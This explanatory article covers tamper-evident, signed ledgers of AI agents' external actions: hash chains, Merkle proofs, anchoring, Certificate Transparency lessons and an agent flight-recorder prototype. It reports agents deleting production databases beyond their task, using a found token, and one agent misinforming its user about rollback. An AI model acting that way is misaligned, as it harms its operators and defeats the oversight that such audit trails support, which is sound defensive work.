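# Signed, tamper-evident ledgers of what AI systems do to external systems

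## What a signed ledger of an AI's actions is

A signed ledger of an AI agent's actions is an append-only record of what the agent did to systems outside itself, secured with cryptography so that readers can detect later changes. An AI agent here is a language model and the software that lets it act, for example by reading mail, querying databases, editing files or moving money. The organisation that runs the agent, its operator, usually also keeps its logs.

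The need for such a ledger becomes clear after something goes wrong. Suppose an agent has sent a supplier's payment to the wrong account. The supplier, the bank and the operator all want to know what the agent did, in which order and with whose permission, but the only record is a log file on the operator's server. The operator could have edited the file to look better, or an intruder who had steered the agent could have edited it to hide that. The agent could also have edited it if it had write access to the disk. The supplier can't tell from an ordinary text log whether it was edited.

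Proposals to put recorders into machines predate agents built on language models. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) argued that robots should carry a recorder like an aircraft's flight data recorder, so that investigators could learn how and why a robot caused an accident. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) drafted an open standard for one in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage and colleagues (2020) judged audit trails immature in AI and asked standards bodies to write requirements for safety-critical systems. Those requirements would have to settle trade-offs involving completeness and tamperproofing, among others. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to agents in *Visibility into AI Agents*. Both the companies that deploy agents and the services that agents use would keep activity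 logs. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* listed auditability, including tamper-evidence, as a principle for agents.

### What an entry holds

Chan and colleagues use "tool" or "service" for any external system that an agent works with, such as a flight-booking site. An action that takes information from such a system, such as opening a file or fetching a web page, is a read. An action that changes the system, such as updating a database row, sending an email or paying a bill, is a write. Even a web request meant as a read sends its address and parameters to somebody's server, and an agent can put confidential text into them. A ledger of writes alone would therefore miss some leaks, as well as what the agent had seen before it acted.

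External actions don't include what the model computes between them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a prototype of such a ledger, records the actions the model proposes and their results, and deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning text.

Each entry describes one action and has to record who acted, what they did, with which arguments, when, on whose authority and with what result. Not every published design records all six. The receipt in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) holds the tool's name, fingerprints of the input and output, a time and a duration, but has no field for authority. *Mandato* (2026) adds a reference to the exact mandate (the signed permission under which the agent acted) and a trace of how the system checked the call against it.

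The recorded result needs to show more than success or failure. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) distinguishes four outcomes of a call: the tool ran and succeeded, the tool ran and reported a failure, the system rejected the call before anything ran, or the tool's server crashed midway. An entry that recorded a crashed call as never having run could hide a payment that went through. The design therefore marks crashed calls, and server errors it does not recognise, as executed but unsuccessful.

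### Four places to write it

Who could have falsified an entry depends on which program writes the ledger. This is usually the harness, the software that drives the model and makes its tool calls. In *Tool Receipts*, the harness executes the call, signs a receipt and passes the model only the output and the receipt's number. The model never holds the signing key, so it cannot produce a valid receipt for a call that never ran. This is a good defence against a model that makes things up, but not against whoever controls the harness. *Epistemic Guard* adds that a recorder inside the agent's process shares memory and environment variables with the agent, which is dangerous if planted instructions have taken the agent over. It therefore puts the recorder in a separate process between the agent's software and its tools. That process also removes the signing secrets from the environment of the tool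 servers it starts.

A gateway is a component outside the agent's control that the agent's external actions must pass through. *aiAuthZ* (2026) moves both the permission check and the ledger off the agent's machine and leaves no keys there. A gateway can record only what passes through it, so if an agent finds a way around it, the actions it takes that way leave no entry.

The receiving service, such as a bank or mail server, is the best source on what happened at its end. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service performs or refuses the action, writes a receipt, encrypts it for the agent's owner, signs it and submits it to a public log. The operator takes no part in this. But every service has to cooperate, and each one, as Chan and colleagues note, can observe only the activity that concerns it.

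That leaves the model provider, the company whose servers run the model. It has the text that went into and out of the model, including the model's requests for actions and the results the harness reported back. It cannot tell whether the harness carried out a request or reported the result faithfully. Its copy is still useful because it is independent. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that such copies matched, byte for byte, a ledger that the test environment kept outside the harness.

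### Four entries in a chain

In the misdirected payment example, a gateway owned by the operator writes the ledger entries. Every entry names the same agent and the same authority, the finance manager's standing permission to pay invoices.

| Entry | Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02 | Read: open invoice 118 in the mailbox | Invoice for €4,000, account ending 7731 |
| 2 | 14:03 | Write: change the supplier's account in the database to the one ending 7731 | Row changed |
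| 3 | 14:04 | Read: look up the company's bank balance | €52,000 |
| 4 | 14:05 | Write: pay €4,000 to the supplier's account on file | Bank accepted the payment |

The invoice was a forgery, and entry 2 is where the agent fell for it.

To protect the entries, the gateway first needs a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) requires that the function be easy to compute and that it be infeasible to find two different inputs with the same hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte hash. Because a single extra space would change the hash, the gateway has to write each entry in one fixed form, with the fields always in the same order, before hashing it.

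In a hash chain, each entry after the first contains the hash of the previous entry, computed with the hash function H. Entry 1 contains a fixed starting value, entry 2 contains h₁ = H(entry 1), entry 3 contains h₂ = H(entry 2), and entry 4 contains h₃ = H(entry 3). Because h₂ covers all of entry 2, including h₁, each hash depends on everything that came earlier. The latest hash, h₄ = H(entry 4), is the head of the chain, and no entry contains it yet.

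The gateway also signs each entry. A digital signature is a value made with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can use it to check who signed the data and that the data are unchanged. *Tool Receipts* instead uses a code that takes less computation and is made and checked with the same shared secret. Anyone who can check such a code could also have forged it, so it does little to settle a dispute between two parties.

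There are six ways to falsify a ledger like this.

| Attack | Applied to the example |
|---|---|
| Edit | Turn entry 2 into a harmless look-up of the supplier's account |
| Delete | Remove entry 4 |
| Reorder | Swap entries 2 and 3 |
| Fork | Show the supplier one version of entry 2 and the auditor another |
| Omit | Never write down a further action, a mail from the agent to the forger |
| Fabricate | Write an entry for a check of the invoice that never took place |

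If someone changes entry 2 and leaves the rest of the file alone, any reader can recompute H(entry 2) and see that it differs from the h₂ inside entry 3. The reader needs only the file and the hash function. Swapping entries 2 and 3 breaks the links in the same way.

If someone restores entry 2 and deletes entry 4 instead, entries 1 to 3 still link up and their signatures are still valid. The file looks like a sound ledger of three actions, with no record of the payment. A reader can detect the deletion only if they already have the original count of four entries, the hash h₄, or a copy of the entry from outside the file. In tests, Bindschaedler and colleagues found that a chain by itself exposed edits and deletions everywhere except at the last entry.

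In the third case, somebody edits entry 2 and then repairs the chain. They compute a new h₂ and put it into entry 3, which gives a new h₃ for entry 4 and finally a new head h₄′. A laptop does this in an instant. If an intruder without the signing key made the edit, the signatures on entries 2, 3 and 4 no longer match, and anyone with the public key can detect it. If the operator made it, they can re-sign the entries, because they own the gateway and its key, and every check on the file passes. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, acknowledges that chaining alone does not stop an attacker from replacing the whole log with a new chain. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article on an open-source recorder for agents, likewise notes that someone can delete a day's entries and re-seal the chain, and the file stays consistent.

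### Checkpoints, anchors and timestamps

Someone who received h₄ before the rewrite can catch the operator. A checkpoint is a ledger's length and latest hash at one moment, held by another party. Suppose the gateway sent the supplier a signed checkpoint, (4, h₄), at 14:06. When the operator later produces the rewritten ledger, the supplier recomputes the chain, gets h₄′ instead of h₄, and knows that something has changed. The supplier can use the same checkpoint to detect the deletion of entry 4. It doesn't need to have seen any entries in advance.

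If the supplier held only the 14:02 checkpoint, (1, h₁), it could vouch only for entry 1, and the operator could rewrite everything after it. More frequent checkpoints therefore leave less recent history open to rewriting. *AuthGuard-R* suggests sending a checkpoint after every privileged action in a high-risk deployment and at the end of each mission in a low-risk simulator.

Who holds the checkpoint matters just as much. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) observes that an append-only log inside the operator's own domain does not by itself remove the need to trust the operator. The usual answer is anchoring, in which the operator publishes the checkpoint somewhere it cannot change it afterwards, such as a public log, a blockchain or a newspaper. The company Surety has run a chain on Haber and Stornetta's design since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how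 to time stamp a digital document* (2020) includes photographs from 2018 of Haber with the chain's then-current hash circled in the *New York Times*. To change the entries behind a published hash unnoticed, Surety would have to recall the printed papers. Anchors must also remain findable. Haber and Stornetta say in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* that their scheme depends on the reliable availability of certain hash values.

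The times in the example come from the gateway's own clock, which the operator can set. A trusted timestamp uses an outside clock. A timestamping authority receives a hash, adds the time and signs both. RFC 3161 is the internet standard for this, and *Mandato* applies it to its periodic checkpoints. A timestamp from 14:06 shows that the data existed by then, but not when the payment took place. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) explain how to establish the latest and earliest times a document could have been made. Using the document to cause an event that others can observe shows that it existed before that event. Including something that nobody could have predicted before a given moment shows that the document was made after that moment.

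Haber and Stornetta did not want to trust the authority either, so in their 1991 scheme it includes part of each certificate in the next one. Part of a back-dated certificate would therefore have to appear in later certificates that customers already hold. Haber and Stornetta acknowledge that the authority could still fabricate a whole chain, long enough that even the most suspicious challenger would give up checking it.

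### Checking one entry without the rest

With a chain, the supplier needs the whole file to check one entry, and the operator may not want to hand over a ledger that also covers its bank balance and its other suppliers. A Merkle tree solves this. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), the specification of a public log of website certificates, describes it briefly as a binary tree in which each node above the leaves is a hash of its children. For the same four entries, without their chain links, it looks like this:

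```
              root = H(p, q)
             /              \
      p = H(a, b)        q = H(c, d)
       /      \           /      \
      a        b         c        d
   entry 1  entry 2   entry 3  entry 4
```

Here a is the hash of entry 1, b is the hash of entry 2, and so on. The root, the single value at the top, commits the operator to all four entries. A checkpoint now consists of the number of entries (four) and the root.

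Suppose the supplier holds that checkpoint and asks about entry 2. The operator sends entry 2, its position in the ledger and two hashes, a and q. The supplier hashes the entry to get b, hashes a and b together to get p, hashes p and q together, and compares the result with the root it already has. If they match, entry 2 was in the ledger in exactly this form when the operator issued the checkpoint. If the operator had sent the harmless look-up instead, b would have been different, and so would p and the root. To pass the check, the operator would need to find other values for a and q that produce the old root, which would require breaking the hash function.

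The two hashes form an inclusion proof, which Dahlberg, in *Transparency log verification algorithms*, defines as the minimum number of hashes needed to recompute the root from a leaf. The supplier learned nothing from it about the bank balance beyond a hash. (An operator should still mix a random value into short entries, or a curious reader could hash guesses until one fits.)

Each doubling of the ledger adds one hash to the proof, so a ledger with 80 million entries needs a proof of about 27 hashes. Crosby and Wallach (2009) built a log of that size for *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. Their prototype returned a 3 KB proof, where a classic hash chain might have required 800 MB. Unlike earlier work, they also assumed that the party writing the log may be dishonest from the start.

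Such a party can fork the ledger by signing one root for the supplier and a different one for the auditor. Each of them sees a flawless record, and neither can detect the fork alone. They have to compare checkpoints, or the operator has to publish them where everybody reads the same one. Two different signed roots for a ledger of the same length are strong evidence of a fork. For checkpoints of different lengths, Crosby and Wallach describe a second kind of proof, now called a consistency proof, which shows that the later ledger extends the earlier one.

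A signed ledger reveals tampering only if someone checks it. Crosby and Wallach write that "tamper-evidence requires auditing", and their scheme assumes at least one incorruptible auditor. An operator who knows that no one will ever check an entry can change it without being caught.

### "Immutable", and the intruder's arrival

People often call such ledgers "immutable", which here means that a person who holds the right checkpoint and uses it can detect changes. No hash prevents anyone from deleting a file. Schneier and Kelsey state in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that preventing deletion takes write-once hardware or a paper printout, and that cryptography can only guarantee that somebody detects the loss.

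Some designs allow sensitive content to be erased. *aiAuthZ* computes its chain over hashes of that content and keeps the content itself in encrypted columns. After the retention period, it clears those columns and appends an entry recording the erasure. The content is permanently deleted, but the chain still verifies, and the fact and outcome of each decision remain provable.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a log for a machine that can be trusted until an attacker takes it over. The machine shares a secret key with a trusted computer elsewhere. After writing each entry, it replaces the key with the key's hash and destroys the old key. An intruder who arrives after entry 2 finds the key for entry 3 but cannot reverse the hash to get the earlier keys. The intruder can delete entries 1 and 2 but cannot forge replacements, and the trusted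 computer will discover the deletion at the next contact.

Cryptography cannot protect entries written after an intruder takes control of the machine, because the machine then writes whatever the intruder wants. Kelsey repeated this caveat years later in a message preserved in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), saying that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". If somebody took over the gateway at 14:03:30, entries 1 and 2 can still be trusted, but entries 3 and 4 may contain anything the intruder chose to write. The practical advice is to send entries to the trusted computer at least as often as one expects a break-in.

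### Unchanged, complete, true

Integrity means that nobody has changed the entries since the gateway wrote them. Completeness means that the ledger contains every action it should. Truth means that the entries describe what happened. The techniques covered so far provide only integrity.

At 14:06 the agent also mailed the forger a confirmation with a contract attached, but the gateway made no entry. The chain still links up, the signatures are valid, and the root matches the checkpoint. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof that no check of the signed entries and checkpoint can detect such an omission, because they are the same whether the agent broke a rule and the audited party left the entry out, or the agent kept the rule. One authentic entry can refute the claim that the agent never mailed an outsider, but no number of them can establish it unless independent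 records exist that would have shown the mail.

*Mandato* overstates what a ledger can prove when it says that an auditor can verify completeness as well as integrity without trusting the operator. The claim is fair for the records that its checkpoints cover, since a missing record would leave a visible gap. It holds for actions that never reached the recorder only if the agent had no way to bypass the recorder, which an auditor cannot verify from the ledger. Bindschaedler and colleagues are more careful and explicitly list completeness as a non-goal.

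Fabricated entries pass the same checks. If a gateway signs an entry for an invoice check that never happened, the entry is still valid. Dai and colleagues note that a seal shows that a record has not changed, not that it was true when written. A second record of the same actions, kept by a party other than the harness, helps against both omission and fabrication because somebody can compare the two.

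In the example, the bank is such a party for entry 4, and the forger's mail provider might be one for the missing mail. Entry 2 is harder to corroborate because it records a change to a row in the operator's own database, which involved no outside service. The closest thing to a second record is the model provider's copy of the request, which shows the requested change but not what the database did.

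## Certificate Transparency, a public ledger that has run for over a decade

The largest working system of tamper-evident ledgers records website certificates and does not involve AI agents. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) specified the original version in *Certificate Transparency*. Hashes and signatures don't ensure that everything that belongs in a ledger gets into it. The system's history matters for agents because it offers a partial solution to this problem.

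A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular website. Browsers use it to tell the real site from somebody who has intercepted the connection. Organisations called certificate authorities issue certificates, and each browser or operating system has a list of authorities it trusts. There are hundreds of these authorities, and a mistake or break-in at any one can endanger sites that have never dealt with it.

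In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates without the site owners' consent. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk (2025), attackers used them, including some for Google, to spy on Iranian users' connections. The signatures were genuine, so browsers accepted the certificates. Google had no public list it could check for certificates issued in its name.

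### From submission to refusal

Before an authority issues a certificate, it sends a draft to several public logs. Each log is a Merkle tree of certificates, run by a company such as Google or Cloudflare. The log's operator replies at once with a signed timestamp, promising to add the certificate within a set period, usually 24 hours. The authority puts these timestamps into the finished certificate and gives it to the website.

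The operator then adds the certificate to the tree and signs the new root together with the time and the number of entries. This signed tree head is the log's checkpoint. Anyone can download the entries, and programs called monitors do so continually to find certificates that a site's owner wouldn't recognise.

When someone visits the site, the browser checks the certificate for promises from logs. Google's Chrome requires promises from two logs if the certificate lasts up to 180 days and from three if it lasts longer. The logs must have at least two different operators. An authority can still issue an unlogged certificate, but without the promises, an up-to-date copy of Chrome will reject it and the connection will fail.

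Google introduced the rule in stages, starting with one premium class of certificate in 2015 and extending it to all certificates issued after 30 April 2018, according to Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* documentation. Authorities still make mistakes in following it. agwa.name's *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025) counted 16 authorities in a single week that had mishandled a move to new logs and issued certificates that browsers rejected.

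Certificate authorities had little reason of their own to log certificates. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) points out that logging does not protect an authority's customers, because an attacker can try a different authority. Google had to threaten to reject unlogged certificates, and had to make logging easy enough for the threat to be credible.

The signed promise was the main concession, made because websites expect a certificate within seconds and could not wait hours for the next tree head. But a browser that checks the promise does not know whether the log operator kept it. If a certificate authority colluded with two log operators, Chrome would accept a certificate that was never publicly logged. The browser could ask the log for an inclusion proof, but that would tell the operator which site the user was visiting. *Accountability in Certificate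 Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) found no major browser that does this. Chrome instead checks a small sample of connections against Google's own copy of the logs, which leaves users relying on Google.

### Checking today's log against yesterday's

A monitor also has to check that the operator has only added to the log and has not rewritten it, which it does with a consistency proof. Suppose the monitor kept yesterday's tree head, from when the log held three certificates, and the log now holds seven. In this example, which follows one by Laurie and colleagues, the letters a to f and j are the hashes of single certificates.

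```
                     root = H(k, l)
                   /                \
         k = H(g, h)                l = H(i, j)
         /         \                /         \
  g = H(a, b)   h = H(c, d)   i = H(e, f)      j
    /    \        /    \        /    \         |
   a      b      c      d      e      f        |
   1      2      3      4      5      6        7
```

Yesterday the third certificate had no neighbour, so the root was H(g, c). The operator now sends the monitor the hashes c, d, g and l, and the monitor does two calculations with them.

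1. It computes H(g, c) and compares the result with yesterday's root.
2. It computes h = H(c, d), then k = H(g, h), then H(k, l), and compares the result with today's root.

If both match, the first three certificates are unchanged and in the same order. If the operator had replaced certificate 2 overnight, today's tree would contain a different g. Sending the old g would make the second comparison fail, and sending the new one would make the first fail. The operator cannot send a different g for each comparison, because the monitor uses the same one in both.

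The proof contains at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes for a log of n entries. For a billion certificates, that is 31 hashes, or just under a kilobyte.

### Two versions of one log

A consistency proof only checks a log against what the same reader saw earlier, so it cannot expose a fork, where different readers are shown different versions of the log. An operator who wants to hide a certificate from a site's owner can show the owner a second tree that omits it. If the operator keeps adding to that tree every day, it will pass every check the owner makes.

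To expose the fork, readers have to compare tree heads through a channel the operator does not control. *Fortress* (2026) describes a server that carries its users' messages. It can show Alice one post and Bob another, then intercept the messages that would have revealed the difference. Laurie and colleagues expected everyone who used the logs to exchange tree heads, a practice known as gossip, but left the method to a later document. Browsers don't normally talk to each other, and Educated Guesswork knew of none that had ever implemented gossip. Monitors can compare tree heads more easily. Google runs its own monitor, which checks that each log's tree is consistent and that certificates are in it (Acer, 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*).

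Independent witnesses can compare tree heads on everyone's behalf. A witness stores the last tree head it signed for a log. When the operator presents a new one, the witness checks the consistency proof between the two and adds its own signature, called a cosignature, only if the proof is valid. If there are five witnesses and readers require three cosignatures to accept a tree head, two conflicting versions would need six, so at least one witness would have to sign both. An honest witness would refuse, because the second version does not extend the first. Witnesses don't check whether the certificates themselves are legitimate, so they will cosign a log full of fraudulent ones.

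Comparing tree heads also doesn't catch an operator who signs a promise and never adds the certificate, since all readers then see the same tree with the same gap. Treitz used an automated proof tool to examine when the system can identify everyone responsible for a bad certificate. The basic system can do this only if the log is honest. Checking promises against the log, as Chrome does for its sample, can remove the need to assume an honest log, but gossip cannot.

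### The logs in 2025 and 2026

Treitz says that certificate authorities issue tens of millions of certificates a day. Few organisations log them. Chrome and Firefox each trust seven log operators, and Safari trusts eight. One operator, Let's Encrypt, is also a large certificate authority. Aas (2025) says in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that Let's Encrypt issues more certificates in one day than existed in total in 2013.

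The original design scaled poorly with this growth. Let's Encrypt started a new database for every six months of entries, and each still reached 7 to 10 terabytes. The yearly bill was approaching seven figures. Monitors that tried to read every entry overloaded the logs, and limits on their requests slowed down the people looking for bad certificates.

Newer logs publish the tree as fixed files of 256 hashes or certificates each, which cheap storage can serve without computing anything. The operator also adds each certificate to the tree before returning the signed timestamp, rather than promising to add it within a day. Chrome allows these logs a delay of at most one minute. Let's Encrypt scheduled the shutdown of its old logs for 28 February 2026. In November 2025, DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed on behalf of the Chrome team to stop requiring an old-style log for each certificate.

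A further redesign, *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Westerbaan, Valenta and Valsorda, 2026), would remove the reliance on promises by building logging into the certificate. In an earlier IETF draft of the same name (2025), a full certificate carries an inclusion proof and several cosignatures, so a browser could check that the certificate is in the log without revealing which site the user is visiting.

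### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Millions of devices find websites using a service run by the network company Cloudflare at the address 1.1.1.1. On 3 September 2025, *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), a post to a public mailing list, reported that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, had issued certificates for that address and that three were still valid. Cloudflare hadn't asked for them. Anyone who held the matching private key and could intercept traffic might have impersonated the service to devices that trusted Fina. Windows trusted Fina by default, while Chrome, Firefox and Apple's products did not.

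Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina issued twelve certificates between February 2024 and August 2025. The first had been in public logs for about eighteen months. Fina had already revoked nine of the twelve, some within minutes, but the oldest of the other three had been valid since May 2025.

Cloudflare was among the organisations best equipped to notice the certificates, because it runs logs and a monitor that warns customers about certificates issued for their domains. But the monitor failed to raise alerts for certificates issued to bare IP addresses like 1.1.1.1. Cloudflare had also not switched on alerts for all its domains, because its many legitimate certificates triggered too many alerts and it had not built good enough filters for them. Outsiders noticed instead. Someone posted about the certificates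 on Hacker News on 1 September, and Cloudflare's staff misjudged two direct reports over the next two days before they saw one on a public mailing list. Cloudflare declared an incident within 70 minutes of seeing that report, Microsoft was blocking the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning.

*Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, written for Fina by miroslav.perincic, reported thirteen faulty certificates, including one for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle. Staff had made them for internal tests and entered the wrong addresses, and Fina's periodic audits had concentrated on customers' certificates. By the evening after Zhang's message, other readers of the list had searched the logs and found Fina certificates for private network addresses and for names with spaces in them, which had also been public but unread. Someone who knows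 which certificates should exist has to check the logs, because, as Laurie and colleagues warned in 2013, logs "do not themselves detect misissued certificates".

Cloudflare calls the detection lucky, because most programs that look up websites' addresses do not require certificates to be logged, so Fina could have left these out. Fina did not put 33 other valid certificates of one type in any log. According to DigiCert's support article *Logging all public trust TLS/SSL certificates to CT logs*, Google has required authorities to log every certificate since June 2026, and DigiCert now logs its test certificates too. But Google can impose that rule only on authorities that want Chrome to trust them, and Chrome did not trust Fina.

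A log entry proves that Fina signed the certificate, but not why it did so or whether anyone used it. Fina said that the certificates were tests and that it had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse but could not verify Fina's account.

### What carries over to AI agents

Certificate Transparency succeeded because it logs a narrow type of record, browsers reject certificates that aren't logged, and site owners have a reason to check the logs. Ledgers of AI agents' actions meet each of these conditions only in part.

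All certificates have the same few fields, so the owner of a domain can search for its name and check whether it requested each certificate listed. An agent's entry could describe almost anything. In the misdirected payment, the order to the bank looked like any other, and only someone who knew the supplier's real account number could have spotted the fraud. Certificates are also already public, since every visitor to a site receives one, while an agent's entries contain invoices and bank balances. The operator could publish hashes of the entries instead, but the supplier can't search hashes for its own name. A log limited to payments, with fixed fields and restricted access, would resemble Certificate Transparency more closely than a log of everything an agent does would.

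Certificate Transparency discourages omission because browsers reject unlogged certificates, and a certificate is useless until a browser accepts it. Some of an agent's actions also depend on acceptance by an outside party. A bank could refuse any payment order from an agent that came without proof of a ledger entry, and a mail server could do the same with messages. This would not work for the altered row in the operator's own database, because no outsider has to accept that change. Reads are also hard to cover, since a website that turned away unlogged agents would have to tell them apart from human visitors. Somebody would also have to persuade thousands of banks and mail providers to refuse business, whereas Google could start with one very popular browser and still took more than three years.

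People with a reason to check the ledger often can't. A supplier whose payment is missing will ask for the entries, but a customer whose data an agent has leaked may not know that the agent exists. Checking is easier when the affected person takes part in the recorded activity. *VCT* (2026), a design for signed records of conversations with language models, has a user's devices compare their latest signed roots over an encrypted channel, which exposes a provider that shows them different histories. Somebody still has to read the entries, though. Cloudflare had every reason to read its own entries but missed twelve certificates among the many it had ordered. The operator of a busy agent would face the same problem, with entries that are much harder to filter.

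## The Agent Flight Recorder, a ledger built for tool-using agents

Certificates are easy to search because they all have the same few fields. The Agent Flight Recorder, a September 2026 prototype by Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, records AI agents' actions in a similarly fixed form. They designed it for failures that build up over many steps and for disputes between organisations that don't trust each other's logs.

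The paper cites an incident from July 2025, when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a "code freeze", a period when nobody was supposed to change anything (Fortune, 2025). The agent then told its user, Jason Lemkin, that he could not roll the database back, but he recovered the data anyway. Because an agent's account of an incident can be wrong, investigators need a record that another program made at the time.

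### Eight fields for one deletion

The recorder writes an entry with eight fields for each tool call. A deletion in April 2026 shows what those fields would hold. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held the production database. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account, including the exact command.

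The Flight Recorder came out five months later, so the right-hand column reconstructs the entry from these two accounts.

| Field | What it holds | The PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool call the model proposed | Send Railway the command `volumeDelete` for volume 3d2c42fb-… |
| Policy evaluation | The rules the system checked, and the outcome | No check reported; Railway ran any deletion that came with a valid token |
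| Human approval | Who approved the call | Nobody |
| Execution | Whether and how the call ran | Railway accepted the request on 24 April and deleted the volume at once |
| Effects | What changed | Production database gone, backups no longer visible |
| Context provenance | Where the information behind the call came from | A staging task, a credential mismatch, and an access token the agent found on the user's machine |
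| Code provenance | Which software was running | Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Delegation provenance | Who passed on the task and the authority | PocketOS, through a token valid for its whole Railway account |

The "intent" field records less than its name suggests. It would show that the agent proposed deleting this volume, but not that the agent believed the volume was a test copy. That explanation comes from the agent's answer when PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked it about the deletion afterwards. The agent wrote that it had guessed.

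Bindschaedler and colleagues leave everything inside the model out of the ledger, including the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes before it acts. There is a good case for this, because an investigator can compare a proposed call with the call that ran, and the service at the other end may have its own copy, but the investigator has no similar way to check the reasoning text. The ledger therefore records the action the model proposed but doesn't establish why the model proposed it.

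The effects field is the hardest to fill in correctly. Crane reported that the call had also deleted all the volume's backups. Railway later restored the whole database, because it keeps separate backups off site and the old deletion command had only made the volume's backups look unavailable. A recorder that copied the service's immediate reply could not have captured any of this, so somebody would have to add a later entry once the real damage was clear.

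When the recorder writes the policy and approval fields also matters. If it writes the whole entry after the call has run, a reader can't tell whether the check came first. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft standard for similar hash-chained records, added a field in August that shows whether the record was written before, during or after the action. For high-risk systems, the draft requires a record of the authorisation decision before any action that changes an external system. A recorder could falsify this field too, but an outside timestamp on the earlier record would make that harder.

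### From an entry to a published root

The same entry must always produce the same bytes, or its hash will change. Ordinary JSON, the text format most logs use, doesn't guarantee this. The recorder therefore uses CBOR, a compact binary format, in a deterministic form that fixes the order of the fields and how each number is written.

The entries form a SHA-256 hash chain. After every 100 entries, the recorder closes the batch, which Bindschaedler and colleagues call an epoch, and builds a Merkle tree over it. If M_t is the Merkle root of epoch t, the epoch root is

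R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})

where ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end before hashing. Since R_{t−1} already depends on R_{t−2}, each epoch root commits the operator to everything since the ledger began.

The operator then anchors R_t on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Each anchor contains the 32-byte epoch root and a pointer to the previous anchor, but none of the entries' content.

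Suppose an agent has taken 1,000 actions and a reader wants to check entry 437, which is in epoch 5 (entries 401 to 500). The reader hashes the entry and combines the result with at most seven other hashes to get M₅. They then hash M₅ together with R₄ and compare the result with the R₅ on the blockchain. Seven hashes take up 224 bytes, and the reader needs no other entry.

### Opening three entries out of a thousand

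The recorder encrypts each entry with its own key so that an operator can show an auditor some entries and keep the rest private. It computes these keys from a single epoch key with HKDF, a standard function for deriving many keys from one. Someone with the epoch key can compute the key for any entry in that epoch, but someone with only an entry's key can't work out the epoch key or the key of another entry.

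To show the auditor three of the 1,000 entries, the operator hands over the three encrypted entries, their keys and an inclusion proof for each. The auditor decrypts the entries and checks them against the anchored roots. The auditor then knows that these three are genuine, but the other 997 remain unreadable. If the operator chose the three, it may have left out an embarrassing entry. The auditor can reduce this risk by naming the positions to be disclosed, for example every entry between the last correct payment and the first wrong one.

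All of this depends on keeping the epoch key secret. If the operator discloses it by mistake or an intruder steals it, anyone who has it can derive all 100 entry keys and read the whole epoch. Other epochs stay unreadable as long as their keys do not depend on the exposed one.

The same derivation makes data harder to erase. Deleting one entry's key doesn't make the entry unreadable while the epoch key exists, because the operator can compute the entry's key again. The operator must also destroy the epoch key, after first saving the individual keys of the other 99 entries to keep those readable. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this satisfies data-protection law.

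### How much the recorder slows an agent down

Most of the actions in the tests were synthetic. A program generated up to 10,000 tool calls in eight categories, including file access, shell commands and database queries, and about 15 per cent of them ran at the same time as others. Bindschaedler and colleagues repeated the timing tests 30 times with different random seeds but ran the tampering and search tests only once each.

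They also replayed five recordings of SWE-agent, an agent that fixes bugs in software. The recordings contained only 38 actions, all of them shell commands, file edits or file reads. None involved a human approval or a delegation, so the tests didn't cover those two fields with real data.

The Agent Flight Recorder paper compares five versions of the recorder, each with one more layer than the last, to find out what each part contributes. The first version is a plain JSON log with no protection.

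| Version | Median time per entry (µs) | Change from plain log (µs) | Size per entry (bytes) | Change from plain log (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 | – | 272 | – |
| Fixed fields in CBOR | 6.0 | −14.3 | 476 | +204 |
| With hash chain | 48.2 | +27.9 | 477 | +205 |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 | +28.5 | 512 | +240 |
| With anchoring | 47.6 | +27.3 | 512 | +240 |

The complete recorder adds 27.3 microseconds and 240 bytes per entry compared with the plain log. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe it as adding about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but those are its totals per entry. The fixed fields save time because encoding them in CBOR is faster than producing nested JSON, but the hash chain takes more time than they save. On the SWE-agent recordings, the plain log took 2.4 microseconds and the complete recorder added about 14.

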